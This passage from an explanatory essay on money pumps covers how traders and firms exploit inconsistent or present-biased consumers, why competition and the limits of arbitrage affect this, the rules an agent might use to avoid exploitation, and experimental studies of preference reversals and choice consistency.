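To make as much money as possible over the whole two years, a trader has to combine cycles. He has to decide which month's prices to buy each basket at, and there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to match 26 baskets to 26 months. Finding the most profitable match is easier than that number suggests. *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, the 2026 version of Lanier and colleagues' paper on money pumps, shows that it is an example of a well-studied problem, usually illustrated by bakeries supplying cafés at the lowest total cost.

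They also prove that the trader doesn't need to predict what the shopper will buy. If prices and her purchases follow stable patterns, and he knows how often each set of prices occurs and how often she buys each basket, he can make as much per period in the long run as someone with perfect foresight. In the example of the shopper who sometimes buys mostly apples and sometimes mostly pears, one basket costs 9 and the other 6 each week, and which one is cheaper varies. If she wants each basket half the time and each is cheap half the time, the trader can buy the cheap basket every week, keep a stock of both, and sell her whichever she asks for at that week's price. If her choices are unrelated to prices, she pays 7.50 on average and he makes 1.50 a week. If she always wants the expensive basket, he makes 3 a week.

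With a full record of a shopper's purchases, an exploiter can do the calculation easily. It is harder to get the record, pay to store it and persuade her to shop with him, and a cycle in last year's purchases is useless to him if her tastes have changed.

### How a monopolist exploits a naive consumer

Economists who study exploitation have paid particular attention to present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens today. It makes people inconsistent over time, because each day gets that extra weight only when it arrives. A naive person with this bias wrongly expects her future choices to follow her present preferences, while a sophisticated one predicts her future choices correctly.

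Laibson works through a case that lasts three days. On day 1, the consumer values a plan that gives her c₁, c₂ and c₃ units on the three days at

ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

so she cares equally about days 2 and 3. But on day 2 she values what is left at ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, so day 2 now counts twice as much as day 3. She is naive and doesn't expect this change. She starts with 3 units for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3, and she can trade with only one person.

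| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |

On day 1, the trader looks for the plan with the fewest units that the agent considers as good as her own. With these preferences, that plan divides the units in proportion to the weights she gives the days, so it has the form (2x, x, x). Her own plan is worth ln 3 + ½ ln 2 to her, and the new one is worth ln 2x + ln x. The two are equal when x² = 3/√2, so x is about 1.46. The new plan contains 5.83 units, so the trader keeps 0.17 units.

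On day 2, she has 1.46 units for each of the two remaining days, but she now wants more for today. Of the plans she considers as good, the one with the smallest total gives her about 1.84 units on day 2 and 0.92 on day 3. The trader swaps her plan for this one and keeps another 0.16 units.

She paid on day 1 to even out days 2 and 3, then paid again on day 2 to make them uneven. She ends up with less on every day than she had at the start, and loses about 0.33 of her 6 units, or 5.6%. She is only just willing to make each trade, but the trader could make her prefer each one by giving back a tiny part of his profit.

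The same trader can take nothing from a sophisticated consumer with the same preferences. She knows that on day 2 she will want twice as much for day 2 as for day 3, and will accept a trade that gives her this. She therefore judges any offer by the plan it will eventually lead to, which always has the form (c₁, 2x, x). Such a plan is as good as her original one only if c₁ times x is at least 3. Of the plans that meet this condition, the one with the smallest total consumption has c₁ = 3 and x = 1, which is the plan she already has.

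### What happens when traders compete

The trader's profit depends on having no rivals. On day 1 he offers the naive consumer a plan containing 5.83 units in exchange for her 6. If a second trader offers a similar plan with 5.9, she will take that one instead, and the first trader then has to offer more than 5.9. This continues until neither makes a profit and she can exchange units one for one.

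She then chooses 3 units for day 1 and 1.5 for each of the others. On day 2, she again exchanges units one for one and changes the last two amounts to 2 and 1, which returns her to (3, 2, 1). Her preferences are as inconsistent as before and she still hasn't foreseen her own behaviour, but she has lost nothing.

Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that in a competitive market in equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. The theorem holds whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. It also holds for almost any preferences, as long as they are time-separable, which means that the value of a plan is the sum of separate values for each period. This excludes habits, for example, where how much she enjoys coffee today depends on how much she drank yesterday.

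The theorem also requires every trader to take market prices as given, so it doesn't cover the farmer who is the only seller of the apples that someone thinks will save her life.

Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, show that another condition can replace time-separability. It applies to people whose tastes change but who behave in the market as if they didn't. Laibson's consumer is one of these. At any given prices, she spends half of her wealth on day 1, a third on day 2 and a sixth on day 3, whether she is naive or sophisticated. Someone who had always given the three days weights of 3, 2 and 1 would spend the same way. Yet if she is naive, a monopolist can still take 0.33 units from her, even though her spending at given prices doesn't reveal her inconsistency.

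Laibson and Yariv's theorem weakens two common arguments about incoherent consumers. If competition prevents money pumps whatever people's preferences are, pumps won't bankrupt these consumers, so we can't assume for that reason that they matter little to the economy. It would also mean that the scarcity of money pumps isn't evidence that few people have preferences that would allow them.

The theorem assumes that trading is free. In *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trades have a cost, consumers can end up with strictly less than they started with, but that this is plausible only if they misjudge their own future behaviour.

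Suppose each trade in Laibson's example costs 0.06 units in paperwork, and that traders still compete. On day 1 the naive consumer pays 0.06 and divides the remaining 5.94 units into (2.97, 1.485, 1.485). On day 2 she pays again and changes the last two amounts to 1.94 and 0.97. She now has less on every day than the (3, 2, 1) she started with, although nobody has made a profit. A sophisticated consumer would have kept (3, 2, 1), because she would have known that she would undo the first trade.

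### How a fair market can still make her worse off

Laibson's consumer can lose by having access to a market even when trading is free and no one exploits her. Suppose she starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5), which also adds up to 6. On day 1 she trades this for (3, 1.5, 1.5), and on day 2 she trades that for (3, 2, 1). She still has 6 units, so nobody has taken anything from her, but on each of the three days she would have preferred the original plan to the one she ends up with.

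- By her preferences on day 1, the change is as bad as losing 1% of her consumption on all three days.
- By her preferences on day 2, it is as bad as losing 13% of what she consumes on days 2 and 3.
- On day 3, she has 1 unit instead of 1.5.

Being sophisticated doesn't protect her this time. She knows that if she leaves her plan alone on day 1, she will have 3.5 units left on day 2 and will split them into 2.33 and 1.17. Waiting would therefore give her (2.5, 2.33, 1.17), while taking more at once would give her (3, 2, 1), which she prefers on day 1. She likes the plan (2.5, 2, 1.5) even more, but she can't keep to it as long as the market is open on day 2. A contract that bound her on day 2 would help, provided nobody could make money by releasing her from it.

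Competition protects consumers only against losses that become an exploiter's profit. Those may be a small part of consumers' total losses from inconsistency.

### Why even professional traders hold back

Competition also requires enough traders who are able and willing to take part. Financial markets should be the best place to find them, since prices are public, transactions are cheap and the sums are large. In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why traders may leave profitable opportunities alone even in these markets.

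Real arbitrage requires capital and involves risk, unlike the textbook version. A small number of specialists do most of it, mainly with other people's money. Their investors often can't tell whether a specialist's strategy is sound, so they judge him by his recent results.

Suppose two shares give their owners the same claim on the same profits, but one costs 100 and the other 90. A fund buys the cheap share and bets against the expensive one. It will make 10 when the prices meet. But if the gap first widens to 20, the fund has lost 10 on paper. Its investors may take their money out, which forces the fund to close its position at a loss when the potential profit is greatest. A manager who foresees this will bet less from the start.

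Shleifer and Vishny were writing about mispriced assets, but a trader running a money pump on an agent with cyclic preferences would face similar risks. He has to buy goods before he can swap them. If the agent changes its mind or comes back later than expected, he is left with goods he may have borrowed money to buy.

These limits can hurt inconsistent consumers as well as protect them. They discourage people from setting up money pumps, but they also discourage rivals who would otherwise compete the profits away. A trader who has found a victim and paid for his stock may be fairly safe from competition if others can't raise the money to follow him.

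### Hidden fees

A firm can avoid most of an exploiter's costs by making every customer the same offer and relying on some to make a mistake. It doesn't have to know which customers will do so, or lead anyone through a cycle of trades. In a 2006 model by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, a bank charges for extra services that some customers don't think about when they open an account.

Suppose an account costs a bank 100 a year to run, and the extra services cost it nothing. Half of its customers don't foresee the extra fees and pay 60. The other half avoid them, for instance by always keeping a minimum balance, which takes effort they would pay 10 to be spared. The bank earns an average of 30 in fees per customer. Competition with similar banks forces it to pass this on, so it charges only 70 for the account and makes no profit.

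Now a rival opens that charges 100 and has no extra fees.

| Customer | Cost at the bank with hidden fees | Cost at the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't foresee the fees | 70 + 60 = 130 | 100 |
| Avoids the fees | 70 + 10 in effort = 80 | 100 |

The customers who pay the fees would save 30 by moving, but they don't know that. If the rival advertises this, they also learn how to avoid the fees and find they can save 50 by staying. The rival has then paid for the advertising and gained no customers. Laibson calls this the curse of education, meaning that customers who learn about the fees become unprofitable, even for the firm that taught them.

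This is why the fees persist under competition. Competition removes the bank's profit, so the other customers gain from the mistake. They pay 30 less than their accounts cost to run, and the customers who pay the fees cover the difference.

The arrangement breaks down if too few customers make the mistake. If only one in ten paid the fees, the bank would earn an average of 6 per customer from them and charge 94 upfront. Avoiding the fees takes effort worth 10, so customers who did so would bear a total cost of 104 and would do better with the rival. With these numbers, the arrangement works only if more than one customer in six pays the hidden fees.

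This doesn't contradict Laibson and Yariv's theorem. The theorem allows consumers to be wrong about their own future behaviour, but in the bank model some customers are wrong about the price. A customer who didn't know about a fee is uninformed but not necessarily incoherent. If she knew about the fee but wrongly expected to keep her balance above the minimum, she is closer to the naive consumer who trades with the monopolist.

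Laibson lists several markets that resemble the model. One printer cost $29.99, but its owner would spend $2,400 on ink over four years at the recommended 500 pages a month. In a survey he cites, only 3% of printer buyers said they had known the cost of ink per page when they bought their printer.

Experiments on the auction site eBay show more directly that hiding part of a price can pay. If bidders took full account of shipping, a seller who added $1 to the shipping charge would receive bids $1 lower and gain nothing. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran 80 auctions and varied this charge at random. They received $7.54 per auction, including shipping, when shipping was free, and $10.14 when it cost $3.99. In a later set of 76 auctions for iPods, an extra $1 of shipping raised the seller's revenue by $1.13 if bidders saw the charge only at the checkout. It raised revenue by $0.66 if the charge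 was at the top of the page, which means bidders lowered their bids by only about a third of the charge even when it was disclosed.

Some firms try to find out which customers will make mistakes, and they can do it cheaply. Laibson cites a 2018 study of mailed credit card offers by Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar. Less educated people received more offers with low introductory interest rates and high fees for paying late or going over the limit. Issuers relied more on these fees when their customers were better protected against a sudden loss of income, perhaps because issuers earn little from fees that customers can't pay.

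Firms can also profit from customers' confusion when all prices are visible. In another model that Laibson describes, identical firms compete for customers who misjudge the value of each product by a random amount. If these errors follow a bell curve, going from 10 firms to 100 reduces the firms' mark-up by only 39%, and even with a million firms the mark-up is about a third as large as with 10. If every error within a fixed range is equally likely, going from 10 firms to 100 reduces the mark-up by 90%. The mark-up is proportional to the size of the errors, so firms have a reason to make their products harder to compare.

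### Gym members who stay at home

Most of the customers' mistakes in a study of gym contracts seem to have been about themselves. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three US health clubs over three years. Members could pay a flat monthly fee of more than $70 for unlimited visits, or buy a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. At these prices, the monthly contract is worth buying only for members who go more than seven times a month.

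The members who chose the monthly contract went 4.3 times a month on average and paid more than $17 per visit. Over their whole membership, they paid an average of $600 more than they would have with passes.

Monthly members were also slow to leave. The clubs sold annual contracts too, which cost less per month because members had to commit for a year. People who paid extra to be able to cancel any month should have been more likely to leave early, but they were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond the first year. The monthly contract renewed automatically, while the annual one ended unless the member signed up again.

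DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is overconfidence. New members overestimate their future self-control or efficiency, so they expect to exercise often and to cancel promptly if they stop. Someone who knows she has a self-control problem might also choose the monthly contract, because each visit is free once she has paid the fee, and this might get her to go. But that doesn't explain why people who had paid for the right to cancel were so slow to use it.

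The $600 isn't necessarily profit for the gyms. As with the bank, competition may force them to charge lower fees than they could if everyone came as often as planned. The members who do come often would then get part of the money. If all members switched to passes, the gyms would probably also charge more than $10 a visit.

Still, the average member lost about eight times the $77 that a trader could have taken from an inconsistent household over two years of grocery shopping. The gym didn't need to study her preferences or bring her a series of offers. It also faced no competition for her unused visits, because she couldn't sell them to anyone else.

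## Can an inconsistent agent protect itself cheaply?

An agent can keep its money without becoming coherent. Competing traders may protect it, or it could keep its preference cycle and follow a rule that makes it harder to exploit. Whether a rule is worth following depends on which money pumps it stops and how many good trades it blocks. Money pumps seem to be rare, but the rule applies to every offer the agent gets.

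We can try each rule on the same agent. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay up to 2 units for the better option in any pair. It starts with A and meets a trader who runs one of these pumps:

- Standard pump: he offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, at 1 unit each, and leaves if the agent refuses.
- Persistent pump: he makes the same offers, but repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in all. This is the pump that Rabinowicz designed for agents with foresight.
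- Upfront pump, from *Money-Pump Arguments*: he asks for 1 unit to go away and leave the agent with A. If it refuses, he offers B for A at no charge, and leaves if it accepts. If it refuses that too, he offers C for A at no charge.

| Rule | Standard pump | Persistent pump | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each offer on its own | A, less 3 | A, less 3 | C |
| Refuse every trade | A | A | A |
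| Take nothing worse than what it has or gave up | C, less 1 | C, less 1 | C |
| Look ahead | C, less 1 | A, less 3 | A, less 1 |
| Make a plan and keep to it | Not A, less 3 | Not A, less 3 | Not A, less 1 |
| Stop after one full round | A, less 3, but only once | A, less 3, but only once | C |

An agent that starts with A and ends with C and 1 unit less is no worse off by its own preferences, because it would have paid up to 2 units to swap A for C.

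### Refusing trades

An agent that never trades is safe from every money pump, but it also turns down any fourth option, however much better. A milder rule is to trade only when the gain, after paying the price, is at least some fixed margin. With a margin of 1.5, the agent refuses to pay 1 unit for a swap worth 2. The trader can then lower his price to 0.5 and take 1.5 units per round instead of 3. With a margin of 2, he can't charge anything for the swaps.

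An agent loses little by using a margin against weak cycles, but can lose much more if the cycles are strong. The amount depends on its other opportunities. Suppose the good offers it gets are worth anything from 0 to 10 units after the price, all equally likely. A margin of 2 makes it refuse 20% of them, but these are the least valuable ones, so it loses only 4% of the total gains. If the preferences in its cycle were worth 8 units each, it would need a margin of 8 to stop the trader from charging for any of the swaps, and it would lose 64% of its gains from good offers.

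Gustafsson rules out this defence by assumption. He argues that someone who prefers one option to another should be willing to pay some amount, perhaps tiny, to get it. An agent with a large margin would pay nothing for some of the things it prefers. That may be irrational, but it doesn't make the agent poorer when someone tries to money-pump it.

People often behave as if they demanded a margin before trading. In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half of 44 students and let them sell the mugs to the other half. Since chance decided who got a mug, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. In each of four rounds of trading, between one and four did. The typical owner wanted about $5.25, while the typical buyer would pay less than $3. The students had just traded tokens with fixed cash values in roughly the expected numbers, so they understood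 the procedure.

About four in five of the expected sales therefore didn't happen. How much the students lost is less clear. If owning a mug made them like it more, they lost nothing by keeping it. If they were only being cautious, they missed some gains, though probably the smaller ones, because a buyer who badly wanted a mug could still have met an owner's asking price.

This reluctance shrinks with practice. In a field experiment at a sportscard show, published in 2003, the economist John List gave people one of two souvenirs of similar value and let them swap it for the other. About half should have wanted to swap. Around 45% of professional dealers did, but only 23% of other visitors. The frequent traders among those visitors swapped about as often as dealers, while only about 7% of the rest did.

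Frequent traders may already have been less reluctant to trade, but a later experiment that drew some people into the sportscard market suggests that experience also reduces reluctance. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices shrank when people took part in the same market repeatedly, and that copying earlier prices did not fully explain the change. Frequent traders, who are most exposed to a money pump, therefore seem to rely least on reluctance to trade as a defence.

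### Remembering what one gave up

The agent could instead refuse anything it likes less than an option it has or has given up. In the standard pump, it pays 1 unit to swap A for C, but then refuses B because it gave up A and prefers A to B. Repeating the offer makes no difference. In the upfront pump, it refuses to pay for what it already has, refuses B, and takes C for free.

This rule restricts an agent more the more inconsistent it is. It restricts a nearly consistent agent little, because an option that beats its current one will usually beat the ones it gave up earlier too. If the agent's preferences were completely haphazard, as if it had tossed a coin for each pair, an offer it preferred to its current option would also beat all five of five past options only one time in 32.

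The rule can also do harm when something other than a trade changes the agent's position. Suppose someone turns down a job at 60,000 because she already earns 65,000, and then her employer closes. If she follows the rule strictly, she will refuse a job at 50,000 and stay unemployed. The rule needs an exception that lets her ignore past options when she loses her current one involuntarily.

Under this rule, the agent's choices depend on its history. An agent that has given up A for C refuses B, but an agent with the same preferences that started with C accepts it. *Money-Pump Arguments* assumes that this is irrational, on the principle that only the options an agent can still reach should affect its choice. On this view, an agent that holds C and prefers B has no reason to care that it once had A.

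### Looking ahead

An agent with foresight can defend itself against a money pump by predicting how it would respond to the last offer and reasoning backwards from there. This works against the standard pump, in which the trader leaves after a refusal, but not against the persistent pump, in which the trader comes back.

The upfront pump works because the agent looks ahead. The agent knows that if it reaches the last offer, it will swap A for C. It prefers B to C, so it would accept B when the trader offers it. But it would rather pay 1 unit to keep A than end up with B, so it pays the trader. An agent that judged each offer on its own would have no reason to pay.

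The agent can't rely on itself to refuse the last of the three offers. Gustafsson gives the agent's cyclic preferences as the reason, in reply to the objection that it should simply refuse all three.

He designed the upfront pump to avoid a weakness in the persistent one. The persistent pump works only if the agent trusts itself to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. If it expects one mistake to lead to others, it may refuse the first swap. In the upfront pump, every choice the agent predicts it would make ends the trading, so the argument needs much weaker assumptions about what the agent would do after a mistake.

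Foresight also takes information and effort. The agent has to know which offers are coming, and a money pump is one of the few situations where it might, because the philosopher describing it sets the offers in advance. If each of 20 offers can lead to two different situations, the agent has to work through more than a million choices.

### Making a plan and keeping to it

In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) argues that these pumps all rely on the agent deciding on each issue separately. If an agent can do logic and arithmetic, and prefers to be better off, a trader can't exploit it any other way.

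If an agent in the persistent pump chooses at the start how to answer all three offers, it won't choose to accept them all, because it would end up paying for A when it could have A for nothing. The trader therefore can't take it through a full round, although the agent's cyclic preferences don't determine which of the other outcomes it should choose.

The same applies to bets. Someone whose degrees of belief in rain and no rain add up to 1.1 may buy bets on both if she considers them separately, but not if she considers them together. Rabinowicz therefore holds that only agents who make their decisions separately need coherence as a safeguard.

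Making decisions together is fairly easy when the offers arrive together and much harder when they don't. Rabinowicz discusses a case from the philosopher David Christensen that we can restate in terms of football. A fan thinks there is a one-in-five chance that by tonight she will have become gloomy about her team and will give it at most an even chance of winning. She thinks that if this happens, its real chance will be 3/4. A bookmaker sells her two bets now:

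- For 1 unit, a bet that pays 5 if she turns gloomy.
- For 15 units, a bet that pays 20 if the team wins, with a refund if she doesn't turn gloomy.

She loses 1 unit overall whether or not she turns gloomy. If she doesn't, she loses 1 on the first bet and gets her money back on the second. If she does, she makes 4 on the first bet but loses 5 on the second, because the bookmaker buys it back for 10.

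Refusing today's bets doesn't protect her if the bookmaker will come tonight anyway. If she is gloomy by then, he will pay her 10 for a bet on the team that she now thinks is worth 15, so she already expects to lose 1 unit on average. Today's bets turn this into a certain loss of 1, and a small bonus for taking them would make them attractive. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used similar reasoning to show that foreseeing the scheme doesn't help.

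Deciding not to bet tonight would help her if she could stick to it, but making her beliefs consistent over time might not, because she may be right to distrust her later judgement.

Sticking to the plan is the difficult part. Suppose the agent with cyclic preferences decides to make two swaps and finish with B. When the trader then offers A for another unit, the agent prefers A and is free to take it. *Money-Pump Arguments* shows that an agent can reach this point even if it initially ruled out paying for A, because by then it can no longer have A for free. To avoid the loss, it has to refuse A because of its earlier decision, even though it prefers A. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this kind of resolve, but Gustafsson rejects it as a way to avoid money pumps.

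By contrast, Levi later argued, according to Rabinowicz, that deciding separately is itself irrational if the agent could decide on everything together, because it ignores some of the available options. Rabinowicz replies that this demands too much, since nearly every decision leaves out some option that a person could have considered. Deciding on everything together is also difficult because even ten offers that an agent can accept or refuse make 1,024 possible plans, and a plan made now for next month's offers may be wrong by the time they arrive.

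### Stopping after a loss

An agent that can't plan ahead can still stop trading once it has lost something. In the standard pump, it pays 3 units, sees that it has A again and less money, and refuses to repeat the cycle. If it applies this rule to every trader, it pays for only one round of each cycle.

Under this rule, an agent that leaves after any bad deal can miss most of the gains from trade. Suppose an honest dealer will offer it 50 deals, worth 2 units each on average, and one in five turns out badly. If the agent leaves after the first bad deal, it makes only five deals on average and gives up about 90% of the possible gains. It would do much better to leave only when its trades have brought it back to where it started.

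No rule of this kind helps if the first loss is ruinous. In Gustafsson's million-dollar version of the upfront pump, for example, an agent with foresight pays the full million dollars in its first trade.

### When experimenters took people's money

Some experiments have used preference reversals, in which someone chooses one gamble but puts a higher price on the other, to show how quickly people stop after a loss. Arkes and colleagues describe a pair in which the safer gamble has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average, but many people choose the safer gamble and put a higher price on the long shot.

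Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, explains how an experimenter can profit from preference reversals. Suppose someone prefers a safer gamble to a long shot, but prices the safer gamble at $3 and the long shot at $5. The experimenter sells her the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safer gamble, and buys that back for $3. She has lost $2 and has no gamble left.

These reversals are only partly comparable to preference cycles. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman examined 620 reversals by also asking people to choose between each gamble and a fixed sum. Only 10% involved cyclic choices. In about two thirds, people had overpriced the long shot, since they chose a fixed sum over it even though the sum was smaller than the price they had given it.

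Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien published the first of these experiments in 1985. Participants chose between gambles in six pairs, priced all twelve gambles, and then repeated both tasks. In one group, the experimenters took money from participants once for each preference reversal, and Braga gives the averages.

| | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Price gap per reversal, first run | Second run |
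|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody took their money | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Experimenters took their money | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Braga emphasises that reversals fell sharply in the group that lost money. But Arkes and colleagues say that taking people's money reduced the cost of reversals, not their frequency. Both readings fit the figures to some extent, because the group that lost money started with more reversals and ended with about as many as the other group. The drop in price gaps is better evidence of learning, though it occurred in both groups.

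Chu and Chu (1990) found a much larger effect in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. Their participants considered one pair of gambles at a time and lost money immediately if they reversed. They then repeated the same pair until their answers were consistent. According to Arkes and colleagues, reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions in the group with no transaction limit, and from 39 to 5 in the group limited to two.

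The design partly guarantees this fall, because the experimenters kept taking people's money until they stopped reversing. Braga reports that 29 of 83 people reversed on the first pair and needed 1.7 rounds on average to stop. If each round cost $2, as in Braga's example, they would have paid about $3.40 each before stopping. The later pairs are more informative, because only 5 of the 29 reversed on the second pair and none did on the third.

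Arkes and colleagues summarise two later experiments with similar results. In *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003), the share of reversals started at 33%, halved after three rounds, and fell below 5% after nine. In *Rationality Crossovers* (Cherry and Shogren, 2007), all but 2 of 54 people had stopped reversing after three rounds.

### Did people become coherent or only wary?

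The lesson carried over to other choices. Loomes and colleagues report that in the 2003 experiment, people also reversed their preferences less in hypothetical choices where nobody could take their money, including gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In the 2007 experiment, explaining the trick with made-up examples was enough, without people losing anything.

But Cherry and colleagues found that people stopped reversing mostly by lowering their prices for gambles. They may have corrected a mistake, since overpricing the long shot is the main cause of reversals, or they may have learned that naming a high price loses money. Both explanations also fit Cherry and Shogren's finding that people went on to put lower values on other gambles with a small chance of winning, even when they had no second gamble to compare them with.

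To tell them apart, we could offer people a choice between the gamble and various fixed sums. Suppose someone has cut her price for the long shot from $5 to $2.50. If the gamble is now worth only $2.50 to her, she should choose $3 over it. If she keeps the gamble instead, she has only become careful about prices, and she would now lose money in a different way, by selling the gamble for less than it is worth to her.

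People also seem to need an obvious loss, or at least an explanation, to learn from. Loomes and colleagues let people trade gambles repeatedly in a market where nobody ran a money pump, and preference reversals didn't fade. In an earlier experiment by James Cox and David Grether, reversals did fade over repeated auctions. But participants tended to move their prices towards those they had just seen, and in that kind of auction this alone would lower the price of long shots, making reversals less common.

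Loomes and colleagues suggest that confidence tricks are the only money pumps most people see this plainly outside the laboratory. They think people avoid these tricks through simple habits, like ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email, more than by having consistent preferences. People miss little by ignoring such offers because few of them are any good.

### Safe from pumps, but missing gains

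An agent can be safe from every money pump and still do badly, because it may turn down sure gains. Rabinowicz shows this with a reversed money pump. The trader offers the agent B and 1 unit in return for A, then C and another unit for B, then A and another unit for C. If the agent accepts all three trades, it ends up with A again and 3 more units.

But the agent would need more than 2 units to accept B for A, so it refuses, and the trader leaves. Remembering past options makes no difference. Foresight doesn't help either, because the agent knows it would also refuse the later swaps, which are just as unattractive. It gets the 3 units only if it considers the three swaps together. Rabinowicz suggests that missing a sure gain like this is as bad as accepting a sure loss.

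Nobody makes money by running a money pump backwards, so this exact case must be rare. But agents may often miss gains when a good deal is split into separate offers. Suppose Ann and Ben share a household and accept a change only if neither of them objects. One offer would take an hour of free time a week from Ann and give Ben three. Another would give Ann three hours and take one from Ben. Ann vetoes the first and Ben vetoes the second, although accepting both would have given each of them two more hours a week.

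Nobody can pump this household, because it never accepts a change that leaves either member worse off. The same is true of one person with two aims she can't weigh against each other, if she accepts only changes that don't set back either aim. She has no preference cycle, but she has no utility function either, since no fixed rate of exchange between her aims would make her refuse both offers.

To estimate what she misses, suppose each offer changes each of her two aims by an independent random amount between −1 and 1, with all amounts equally likely. If she gave the aims equal weight and accepted every offer with a positive total, she would accept half of them. With a veto for each aim, she accepts a quarter and gets 75% of the gain she would get with equal weights. With three aims, she would get 46%. The veto makes her safe, but the share of the gain she misses grows quickly with the number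 of aims.

Ann and Ben could do better by agreeing in advance to accept both kinds of offer. Even if they expected only one offer and didn't know which kind, the agreement would be worth making because each would gain an hour on average. They would have to see the opportunity, trust each other to keep the agreement, and settle what is fair when the offers favour one of them. People who are good at this shouldn't miss out on much, but many groups can't do it. For example, buyers and sellers in a large market may have no way to make side deals.

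If Ann and Ben made such agreements for every possible offer, they would in effect be trading Ann's hours against Ben's at a fixed rate, and so behaving like a coherent agent.

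## Do less consistent people do worse in life?

People can lose money through inconsistency in many ways and protect themselves in many others, so it is hard to work out their total losses from individual cases. Researchers can instead measure how consistently people choose in a standard task and compare their scores with how wealthy or well informed they are. If inconsistency is expensive, people with low scores should be worse off. The best-known study of this kind found a sizeable difference in wealth, but others found no difference or found that inconsistent people did better.

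### Wealth in the Netherlands

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 25 choices to each of 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each choice, the participant divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one of them, with equal chances. Points had a different price in each account, so she might be able to have 80 points in the first account alone, 40 in the second alone, or a mix such as 40 in the first and 20 in the second. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 choices and paid her €0.25 for each point in the account it drew.

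A cautious participant splits her points fairly evenly, while a bolder one puts more in the cheaper account, and either can be perfectly consistent. Choi and colleagues scored each participant on Afriat's efficiency index, where 1 is perfect consistency. The average score was 0.881. People aged 65 or over scored about 0.05 lower than those under 35, and people with the lowest incomes scored about 0.03 lower than those with the highest. But age, income, education, sex, occupation and family together accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores.

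The researchers then looked at household wealth, which included homes, savings, investments and businesses, minus debts, but not pensions. They used the score of whoever handled the household's finances. In the 517 households where that person was at least 35, a score one standard deviation higher (about 0.13 on the index) went with 18% more wealth, comparing households with similar incomes, education, occupations, ages and family structures.

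The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 33%, and it leaves out households whose debts exceeded their assets. When Choi and colleagues included those households and measured the difference in euros, it was about €13,500 per standard deviation, or roughly 8% of the average household's wealth of €164,130. This result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

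The difference changes little when Choi and colleagues remove some controls or add others, though they don't report it without any controls. The last three rows of the table show their estimates converted into percentages.

| What they controlled for | Extra wealth per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Income, education, occupation, age, sex and family | 18% |
| The same, without education | 19% |
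| The same as the first row, plus risk-taking and conscientiousness | 19% |
| The same as the first row, plus a short reasoning test | 16% |

Wasting a small share of their income can leave less consistent people with 18% less wealth, because wealth is what people have left after spending. Suppose a household earns 40,000 a year and saves 4,000 of it. If bad choices cost it 720 a year and it keeps its standard of living the same, its savings fall by 18%, but it has wasted only 1.8% of its income.

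Housing may be part of the explanation. People who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency were 4.7 percentage points more likely to own a home. Dutch tax rules strongly favoured homeowners with mortgages, so buying may have been a good financial decision that more consistent people were more likely to make. But people who already have money also find it easier to buy a home.

The index can miss serious mistakes. Taking 40 points in one account was a dominated choice when the participant could have had 80 in the other, because both accounts were equally likely to pay. Yet someone who always put everything in the first account, whatever the prices, would get a perfect score. Choi and colleagues therefore calculated a stricter score by adding a copy of each participant's choices with the two accounts swapped, which lowered the average to 0.733. The stricter score added almost nothing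 to the ordinary one in predicting wealth, although it should have helped if avoiding these mistakes makes people richer. This estimate was also imprecise.

### One trait or several?

Choi and colleagues chose wealth because it results from many decisions of different kinds. They concluded that their task measures an ability people use in all those decisions. If so, people who choose consistently in one setting should also do so in others.

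Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had two years of meat and vegetable purchase records for 1,055 regular customers, and they gave the same people 22 choices much like the Dutch ones. The average efficiency index was almost the same in the supermarket (0.946) and the experiment (0.941). But customers who were more consistent in one were no more consistent in the other, on any of the four indices the researchers used.

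Chen and colleagues also ran three tasks with another 302 customers and compared different kinds of supermarket purchases.

| Scores compared | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket purchases and gambles | 1,055 | Close to 0 |
| Gambles and sharing money with a stranger | 302 | 0.41 |
| Gambles and choosing between ham and tomatoes | 302 | 0.31 |
| Sharing money and choosing between ham and tomatoes | 302 | 0.25 |
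| Different pairs of food categories in the supermarket | 822 | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Different pairs of years in the supermarket | 938 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

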